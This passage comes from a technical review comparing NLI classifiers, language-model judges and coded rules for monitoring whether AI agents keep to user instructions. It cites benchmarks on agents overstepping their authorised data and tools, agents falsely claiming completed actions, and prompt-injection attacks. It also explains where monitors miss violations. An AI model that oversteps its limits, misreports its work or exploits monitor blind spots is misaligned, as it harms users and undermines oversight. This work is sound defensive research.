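where *P* is a table of how often agents on that type of task moved from one level to another in earlier runs, and *i* is the current level. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level, "mild", had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. The monitor intervenes when this estimate passes a threshold.

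The researchers ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, producing 357 runs, and kept 72 of those runs for testing. They compared their monitor with a keyword filter and with a smaller model, Claude Haiku, acting as a judge.

| Monitor | Violating runs detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Claude Haiku, one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku, with the three latest steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
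| Cumulative monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The comparison probably makes the cumulative monitor look better than it is, because much the same rules produced both its running record and the labels that counted as correct. Those rules are based on which tools and files the agent used, not on what it wrote, so an email could count as a leak even if the agent had removed all personal details from it. Some of Haiku's answers that were marked wrong may therefore have been right.

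The type of task also predicts most of the labels. All 100 research and communication runs were labeled violations, as were 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the other 157 were. Flagging every research and communication run and every data-handling run would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), about the same performance as the monitor. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the monitor can tell safe sequences from unsafe ones within the same type of task.

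Even an excellent judge lacks information it needs if it considers only one step at a time. For a contradiction check, the software can record where a file's contents came from, as described in an earlier section, and add that record to the premise for any later email that attaches the file.

### Limits that the user never stated

An agent can also overstep when the user has given no relevant instruction. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to draft a follow-up email. The contact record contains everything needed, but the agent also searches the private customer history and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

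They define an agent's authorisation as four limits:

B = (D, T, S, H)

Here *D* is the data the agent may access, *T* the tools it may use, *S* the scope of the task and *H* how long it may continue. These limits come from the environment's policies and from unstated professional norms. The agent drifts if it takes at least one action outside these limits while pursuing the user's goal, without an attacker prompting it.

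The benchmark has 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. Of the 13 models tested, those that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped the limits in 43% to 61% of runs. Overstepping was rarely necessary, since at least one run succeeded within the limits for 86% of the tasks analysed. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs, but it completed only 27% of the tasks.

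These rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. An automated filter accepted a task only if an agent took a forbidden shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test. People who reviewed 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route feasible in 70% of them.

A contradiction check based only on the user's request would miss the mailbox search, because "The agent drafts a follow-up email" is neutral towards "The agent searches a manager's mailbox". Adding "The agent opens nobody else's mailbox" to the premise changes the label to contradiction, but that sentence contradicts the search on its own. By the definition above, the search therefore breaks a separate rule, which somebody has to adopt, rather than implicitly violating the user's instruction. The developer or employer should store such rules as separate instructions,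 labelled with who set them. If the software adds them as background facts, the user may receive an alarm about an instruction they never gave.

### Inventing constraints

With enough assumptions, software can turn almost any action into a violation. Suppose the user wants nobody at Harlow to see the quote, and the agent sends it to Dana at Dunmore. Dana might know Jo Reed, might meet him this week and might show him the quote. If an alarm depends on *k* independent assumptions, each with a probability *r* of being true, the probability that all of them are true is

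r^k

If an alarm depends on three independent assumptions that are each 70% likely, all three are true only 34% of the time. With five assumptions that are each 90% likely, all five are true only 59% of the time. An alarm that depends on one entry in the address book is much easier to justify.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) guarded against this problem in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, a study of how command-line agents cope with unexpected changes to their environment. They had GPT-5.5 analyse each run and list any stated constraints that the agent had visibly broken. The prompt included the instruction "Do not infer unstated constraints."

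The prompt also included a warning against reading stated constraints too literally. If a task forbids root access (full administrator rights), running ordinary commands from a root shell does not by itself break the ban. If a task limits the agent to certain directories, the agent may still use `/tmp`, the usual place for temporary files, as long as it doesn't leave a required file outside those directories.

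"The agent writes files only in `/app`" literally contradicts "The agent writes a temporary file in `/tmp`". Neither a background fact nor extra detail in the action description can remove that contradiction, so the developer has to change the compliance statement, for example to "The agent leaves the files that the task requires only in `/app`". Conventions about what people mean by an instruction therefore belong in the rewriting step, and facts about the world belong in the background.

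The exception for `/tmp` was a design choice for one grader and may not suit every user. A user who restricts an agent to one folder because other people can read the rest of the disk would object to a temporary copy of the payroll in `/tmp`.

A reasonable policy lets the software infer facts but not prohibitions. Learning that Jo Reed works at Harlow helps it apply a ban the user imposed. If it decides that the user would also rather not email Harlow's suppliers, it creates a new ban, and it should ask the user before enforcing it.

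### When readers disagree

People can disagree about an implied violation even when they know the same facts. Havaldar and colleagues had three people label each of 200 pairs from their own dataset. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.71, close to the SNLI figure for entailment. At least two of the three agreed with the dataset's label on 93.5% of the pairs. But all the annotators were members of the research team and had first practised on 16 examples and discussed their answers, so outsiders without that practice would probably agree less often. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that an implication may hold for some readers and not for others, particularly if they come from cultures with different norms.

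Suppose Jo Reed is a freelancer who works at Harlow two days a week, and the agent emails him about a job for another client. One reader may think "anyone at Harlow Ltd" includes him, while another may think the user meant only Harlow's own staff, or only emails about the quote. More information about Reed wouldn't settle this, because the readers disagree about what the user meant. With the party invitation, two readers could agree on what the user wanted but still disagree about how likely Priya is to notice the calendar entry.

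A majority vote among annotators is a practical way to label training data. It is less authoritative here, because the annotators can only guess what the user meant. When a developer tests a check, it makes sense to separately score the pairs on which annotators disagreed, so that the check isn't penalized for matching a reasonable minority label.

During use, the software can ask the user, "Jo Reed works at Harlow two days a week. Does your ban on emailing Harlow include him?" If the user says no, the software should add the exception to the stored instruction so that it doesn't stop the next email to Reed to ask again.

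## How the test compares with language-model judges and coded rules

The two main alternatives to an NLI classifier for checking an agent's actions are a language-model judge and a coded rule. A coded rule is ordinary software that tests the agent's tool call directly, for example by comparing a price with a limit. No published study seems to have tested all three methods on whether an agent obeyed earlier instructions. The closest comparison is on detecting mismatches between what an agent did and what it told the user.

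### A direct comparison on a related task

An agent may write "I've sent the email" when it never tried to send one, or when the mail server rejected the message. In *Epistemic Guard*, Sean Maxwell tests ways of catching such claims. Each case pairs an agent's reply with a record of the tool calls that ran, and the checker should flag any reply that claims an action the record doesn't support. The main test has 250 replies, of which 122 make unsupported claims.

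| Checker | Accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | Sound replies flagged | Median time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier (DeBERTa-v3-xsmall) | 52.8% | 24.6% | 20.3% | 22 ms | None |
| Judge (Mistral-NeMo, 12 billion parameters) | 86.8% | 87.7% | 14.1% | 81 ms | 8,844 MiB |
| Judge (Phi-4, 14 billion parameters) | 86.4% | 100% | 26.6% | 76 ms | 12,214 MiB |
| Text patterns and the record | 64.0% | 30.3% | 3.9% | 0.08 ms | None |
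| Maxwell's own tool | 93.2% | 96.7% | 10.2% | 18 ms | None |

The classifier barely beat the 51.2% that a checker would score by approving every reply. It missed 92 unsupported claims and labelled 73 of them neutral, which a contradiction check lets through. This may be partly because the agent had no tools in 100 of the 250 cases, so the record was empty. An empty record doesn't contradict "I've sent the email" unless the premise also states that the agent did nothing else. Neutral is arguably the correct label for those cases, and a premise such as "The agent took no actions" would have been a fairer test.

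Maxwell also collected 60 replies from agents that did have tools, 26 of them with unsupported claims. The classifier and the Mistral judge both scored 80% on these replies. The classifier missed 12 of the 26 unsupported claims and flagged no sound replies, while the judge caught all 26 but flagged 12 of the 34 sound replies. Since each made 12 errors, the judge is better whenever a missed claim does more harm than a false alarm.

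Accuracy is even more misleading for the text patterns. They caught none of the 26 claims but still scored 57%, because 34 of the 60 replies were sound. The problem grows as violations become rarer. If one pair in 2,000 is a violation, a check that never raises an alarm is 99.95% accurate. High recall isn't enough either. A judge that flagged 35% of harmless actions, the rate at which Mistral flagged sound replies, would interrupt the user about 70 times in 200 harmless actions.

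The judges took less than four times as long as the classifier, because they were small models running on a laptop's graphics processor and each had to write only "allow" or "block". For a developer without a suitable graphics processor, the difference in memory matters more than the difference in speed. The classifier ran on the laptop's main processor, and a DeBERTa-v3 NLI model that comes with Maxwell's tool takes up only 91 MB.

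Maxwell built the tool that came first on the main test, and he labelled or audited much of the data himself. The classifier was one of the smallest in its family, and he left out commercial frontier models as judges, so a developer could use a stronger classifier or a stronger judge. Most importantly, the test compared claims with tool logs, so it is better evidence of how well NLI classifiers do that than of whether they can recognise a broken instruction.

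### How judges frame the question

A language-model judge's verdict depends on what the developer asks it. Many judges in the research literature are defenses against prompt injection, so their developers ask them whether an action serves the user's request.

Task Shield, which Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Task Shield*, describe, begins by extracting the user's instructions into a set T. When the agent proposes a call e, a language model gives it a score s(e, t) for each instruction t, from 0 if the call contributes nothing to that instruction to 1 if it contributes directly. The software adds the scores:

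S(e) = Σ s(e, t), over every t in T

Task Shield treats the call as misaligned only if S(e) = 0. Jia and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, travel, banking and workplace chat while attackers plant instructions in the data. GPT-4o served as both agent and judge. Against the most successful of three attacks, Task Shield cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 2.1% and raised the share of user tasks completed from 50.1% to 69.8%.

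The same formula cannot enforce a prohibition. Take the earlier case of a ban on emailing Harlow followed by Wednesday's request to get the client's approval. An email to J. Reed might score 0.9 on the request, and its score on the ban can't be negative, so the sum stays above zero and the call goes ahead. (This example and the others about Harlow and furniture below are invented.)

AlignmentCheck, an open-source monitor in the LlamaFirewall package, audits an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that someone has hijacked its goal. It treats the user's original request as the only authorised objective. If the original request is the one from Wednesday, an email asking J. Reed to approve the quote is consistent with it.

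OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* guardrail checks a tool call before it runs and the returned data afterwards. It flags functions unrelated to the user's goal and harmful operations that the user didn't request. It deliberately doesn't flag related actions that help to achieve the goal, and the email to Reed again fits that description. The guardrail returns its verdict with the user's goal, a description of the action and a confidence score, so a developer can see what the model compared.

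OpenAI tested the guardrail on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which included a misaligned action. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the conversations without one, the default model, gpt-4.1-mini, caught 98.6% of the misaligned conversations, and the smaller gpt-4.1-nano caught none. These are old models, and newer ones should score well on the test. In the published example, a user asks for a meeting with a colleague and the agent also opens the user's bank accounts. This misaligned action is much more obvious than an email that helps with the task but breaks a ban the user set earlier.

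To enforce stored instructions, a developer has to ask the language-model judge whether a tool call would break the user's instruction. The prompt could contain the user's exact words, the current state of the sign-off, the tool call and the address book's entry for the recipient. It should also let the judge answer that some information is missing. The judge can then consider details that a compliance statement leaves out, including the user's tone.

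*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a similar approach, AgentPex, which checks completed runs against written rules. One language model extracts explicit rules from the agent's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and others judge the run against them. In one run, an airline agent cancelled two duplicate bookings. The benchmark gave it full marks because the database ended in the right state. AgentPex found four messages that broke a rule against combining a tool call with text for the customer. It also flagged the remark that the itinerary "now makes more sense" under a rule against subjective comments.

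AgentPex also lowered the score because the agent hadn't looked up the bookings again after cancelling them. This requirement came from a plan the model had predicted, not from a rule in the prompt. Sharma and colleagues keep predicted plans separate from extracted rules, and a developer who uses a judge to enforce user instructions should do the same.

### Four judges on AgentDojo

A judge's performance also depends on what it reads. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) compared AlignmentCheck with three other judges on 10,536 AgentDojo runs. Attackers had planted instructions in all but 97 of the runs, and 2,480 attacks achieved their goal. The judges had to flag the successful attacks but not the failed ones or the runs without an attack.

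All four judges used GPT-4o and read the user's request and the agent's run. One read only these, and another also read the agent's raw configuration. A third also read a profile that a language model had extracted in advance, listing the agent's purpose, permitted workflows, tools, data limits and prohibited behaviour. The last column gives the AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen successful attack above a randomly chosen other run.

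| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck | 95.9% | 91.2% | 93.5% | 90.9% |
| Run only | 65.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% | 84.3% |
| Run and raw configuration | 68.4% | 91.4% | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| Run and profile | 75.9% | 93.3% | 83.8% | 94.9% |

The judge with the profile had the highest AUROC, and AlignmentCheck had the best precision and F1. Every measure except AUROC depends on the threshold, which was 0.5 for all four judges even though their scores had no common scale. At that threshold, AlignmentCheck wrongly flagged about 100 of the roughly 8,000 other runs, while the profile judge wrongly flagged about 730. A developer who chose the profile judge for its AUROC and kept the 0.5 threshold would get about seven times as many false alarms as with AlignmentCheck.

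AlignmentCheck has the opposite limitation. Its combined figures imply that most of the attacks it missed scored below nearly all the harmless runs, so lowering its threshold would have caught few of them. This may be partly because Copty and colleagues changed it to give a score instead of its original yes-or-no answer.

The improvement from 89.7% to 94.9% is more relevant to stored instructions, because it shows that a model judged better when it read a profile, an organised list of the agent's purposes and limits, instead of the raw configuration. In a second test, Copty and colleagues had another model sort 887 synthetic requests into legitimate use, requests outside the agent's role, attempts to repurpose the agent, and attacks. The average F1 was 0.45 with the raw documents and 0.79 with the profile. However, the benchmark's labels depend on whether a request fits the agent's profile,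 which probably favours a judge that reads one.

A developer who uses a judge may therefore still benefit from rewriting the user's instructions clearly, which an NLI check requires. None of the four judges was an NLI classifier, and the AgentDojo runs tested resistance to attackers rather than obedience to a user's earlier ban.

### What a coded rule can check

Some instructions don't need a language model at all. For a spending limit L, the software keeps a running total T and blocks a purchase at price a if

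T + a > L

*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) lists a limit on tool spending among the properties that counting and arithmetic can express. With the £500 furniture budget from the previous section, the running total T is £370 after the first two purchases. The £160 chair would raise it to £530, so the software blocks that purchase.

Even a counter this simple can let the agent overspend. If the agent starts two £100 purchases at the same moment, the software checks each against a total of £370 and passes it at £470, but together they bring the total to £570. The software should therefore add the price to T before the payment, then subtract it if the payment fails.

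The stored record of the Harlow instruction already contains most of what a coded rule needs. The software can check whether the tool sends email, whether the address book places any recipient at Harlow and whether the record has an end time. If all the fields are correct, the rule will stop Wednesday's email without comparing any sentences. But like a search by field, it misses emails sent indirectly, such as calendar invitations.

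Barke and Murali give a more serious example of a rule that covers too little. An agent has permission to read an email and reply to it, and between the two steps it leaks a password. A rule about reading and sending misses the leak because the log has no category for it. One remedy is to forbid every action the developer hasn't explicitly allowed, but this also blocks useful work that nobody anticipated.

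Two programs can also apply the same rule correctly to the same run and reach different verdicts, because they record the run differently. Suppose a rule forbids acquiring a resource twice without a release in between, and an agent hands a resource to a helper agent. The run passes if the log records the first agent's release before the helper starts, but fails if the log records it after the helper finishes.

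### Combining code and language

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, use code for some conditions and a language model for others. Their system, AgentRx, writes constraints from the tools' documentation, any written policy and the run so far. Each constraint has a guard, which decides whether the constraint applies to a step, and an assertion, which must then hold:

guard false: skip the constraint

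guard true, assertion true: satisfied

guard true, assertion false: violated, with evidence

For the Harlow instruction, the guard could be "The call sends an email and the user has not signed off", and the assertion could be "No recipient works at Harlow Ltd". NLI labels both a weather search and an email to Dana at Dunmore as neutral, but this structure separates them. The constraint doesn't apply to the search because it sends no email, while the email to Dana satisfies it.

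In AgentRx, a program checks assertions about structured data, such as whether two values match, and a language model checks assertions that depend on meaning. In one case, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a constraint that counted the options again from the tool's output, and it recorded the mismatch with the agent's number as evidence.

AgentRx diagnoses runs that have already failed, so its results don't show how often it would stop a sound action. A judge reads the log of violations and tries to identify the step from which the agent could not recover. On retail customer-service tasks, GPT-5 found that step in 29.9% of runs without the log and in 41.0% with a log based on constraints written all at once. On a mixed set of runs from other benchmarks, the log lowered the figure from 51.9% to 47.4%, but writing new constraints at every step raised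 it to 61.5%.

The extra checking raised the cost of a run from $0.05 with the judge alone to $0.18 with all the constraints written at once, and most of the increase came from writing them. Irrelevant violations could also mislead the judge. In one run, a database query failed because of a connection fault, but most of the logged violations concerned the agent's choice of query and database cluster, which suggested the wrong kind of failure.

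SCOPE, the system that Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, describe, turns an entire written policy into a program. The program has three kinds of part: narrow questions that a small language model answers with a label, exact functions that extract or count things, and Python code that combines the results. A program for the Harlow instruction might work like this:

1. An exact function lists the recipients of the email.
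2. Another looks up their employers in the address book.
3. A small model reads each of the user's later messages and answers, "Does this message approve the quote?"
4. The code flags the call if any recipient works at Harlow and no message approves the quote.

An NLI classifier could answer the question in the third step, with the user's message as the premise and "The user approves the quote" as the hypothesis.

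A strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, builds the program by proposing a version and running it on labelled examples. It then writes new examples where the program is likely to depart from the policy, and revises the program. Mazza and Levi tested the resulting programs on four tasks, including deciding whether a customer had raised the same problem often enough to warrant escalation. With gpt-5.4-nano answering the narrow questions, the programs scored between 0.78 and 0.87 out of 1. The same model scored between 0.38 and 0.60 when given each policy in a single prompt.

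Stronger models sometimes did well without the programs. In auditing feedback to users of a fitness app, gpt-5.5 scored 0.94 when it read the whole policy, while the best program on an inexpensive model scored 0.90. But running the programs on an inexpensive model cost 9 to 47 times less than giving the whole policy to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Building such a program takes hand-labelled examples (103 for the fitness task) and up to eight rounds of work by a strong model. This makes sense for a company policy that covers thousands of runs, but for a ban that a user lifts after two days, filling in the fields of a ready-made rule is more practical.

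### Cost, explanations and repeatability

The table compares the methods in their simplest forms.

| | NLI classifier | Language-model judge | Coded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for each pair, but pairs multiply | Higher for each call, but one prompt can cover several instructions | Almost nothing to run, but someone has to write the rule |
| Explanation | Three probabilities and the pair of sentences | Reasons in plain language | The condition that failed |
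| Paraphrase | Handles many, though rewording can change the label | Better in the one direct comparison | Misses any wording or tool that the rule leaves out |
| Outside knowledge | Some general knowledge; the software must supply private facts | More general knowledge; the software must supply private facts | Only what the records contain |
| Repeatability | Same text, same scores | The verdict can change between runs | Same data, same result |

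The earlier example of 200 actions and 10 active instructions gives 2,000 pairs. At the 22 milliseconds per pair that Maxwell measured, an NLI classifier would need roughly 45 seconds to check them in one direction, or 90 seconds in both. OpenAI's default model took a median of 1.5 seconds per check, so a judge that reads all 10 instructions in one prompt would need 200 checks, or about five minutes. These figures come from different machines and texts, but they suggest that many users could tolerate the delay from a judge on a long job. Some models would be much slower, such as gpt-5-nano, which took a median of 5.9 seconds per check.

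Explanations help users decide whether to approve a held action. A language-model judge can write, "J. Reed works at Harlow and you haven't signed off on the quote." Mazza and Levi regard such reasons as less dependable than a program's record, because a model may produce them after reaching its verdict, whereas each verdict from SCOPE follows from labels that anyone can inspect. An NLI check can at least show the user the instruction and the action that it judged to conflict.

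Every method depends on the software to look up private facts, such as who owns an address. A language-model judge has the advantage that its output can flag when a necessary fact is missing.

Language-model judges give the least repeatable verdicts of the three methods. Mazza and Levi ran several systems five times on a task that asked which items on a financial dashboard a user meant. The verdict changed at least once in 37% of cases with gpt-5.5 and 26% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 5% to 7% for SCOPE's programs on two cheaper models. Each case could have several correct items, so the rates may be lower for a single yes-or-no question. If a blocked email goes through on a retry, the user has reason to doubt the check.

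### Letting the classifier screen for the judge

A developer could try to combine the classifier's low cost with the judge's better understanding by running the classifier on every pair and sending only its alarms to the judge. The weakness of this design is that a violation the classifier passes never reaches the judge. The recall of the whole system is

P(classifier flags the violation) × P(judge confirms it, given the flag)

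so it can't be higher than the classifier's recall, however good the judge is.

In Maxwell's 60 live cases, the classifier flagged 14 of the 26 unsupported claims and no sound replies, while the Mistral judge flagged all 26 unsupported claims. If the judge had been given only the replies the classifier flagged, it would have confirmed those 14 and never received the other 12, so the combined system would have performed the same as the classifier alone.

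Sending neutral pairs to the judge as well would have given it 73 of the 92 missed claims on the main test, bringing the total that reached it to 103 of 122, or 84%. But neutral is also the correct label for most of an agent's harmless actions, so the judge would read nearly everything and the classifier would save little.

Lowering the first stage's threshold is more promising, as long as the second stage can remove the extra false alarms. Maxwell's own tool takes this approach, using a small model to find any claim of a completed action and then code to compare the claim with the signed records. With no records to compare, the first stage caught 97.5% of the unsupported claims on the main test but flagged 27.3% of the sound replies. With both stages, the tool flagged only 10.2% of the sound replies and still caught 96.7% of the unsupported claims, a loss of one case.

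The benefit could be large when violations are rare. In the earlier example, the classifier produced about 20 false alarms for an expected 0.9 real ones. Suppose that a judge then confirms 95% of the real violations it sees and dismisses 90% of the false alarms. The expected numbers become

real alarms: 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

false alarms: 20 × 0.10 = 2

share of alarms that are real: 0.86 / 2.86 ≈ 30%

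compared with 4% for the classifier alone. The judge's rates here are assumptions, and the harmless pairs that confuse a classifier may be harder than average for a judge too. Recall falls slightly, from 90% to 85.5%, so the judge makes the alarms more believable but doesn't recover any missed violations.

*AGENT-SENTRY* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter limits on which cases the first stage may decide. The system records the order in which an agent uses its tools and where the data comes from, both in normal runs and in runs under attack. When the agent proposes an action, the system compares the steps leading up to it with those patterns. It decides the case immediately if the steps match only normal runs or only attacks. A language model judges anything ambiguous or unfamiliar. Sequeira and colleagues report that the system stopped over 90% of attacks on their own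 benchmark while preserving up to 95% of the agent's usefulness.

The first stage there isn't an NLI classifier, but a developer could apply the same principle to one by automatically sending the judge any action that uses an unfamiliar tool or is badly described. AGENT-SENTRY's judge also receives only the user's request and the tool calls, never content the agent has retrieved, so an attacker can't send it instructions through a web page. This restriction also limits contradiction checks, because the judge can't check whether an attachment contains the quote.

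Screening by the type of action may work better than screening by the NLI label. A coded rule can send every action that the user can't undo straight to the judge, along with all the active instructions, much as InferAct runs only on critical actions. If 20 of the 200 actions can't be undone, judging them takes about 30 seconds at 1.5 seconds each. Judging the classifier's 21 alarms in the example above would take about as long, but with the coded rule, a wrong label can't keep an irreversible action from being reviewed. The classifier can still check the other 180 actions, such as saving a draft, where the user has time to notice a mistake and reverse it.
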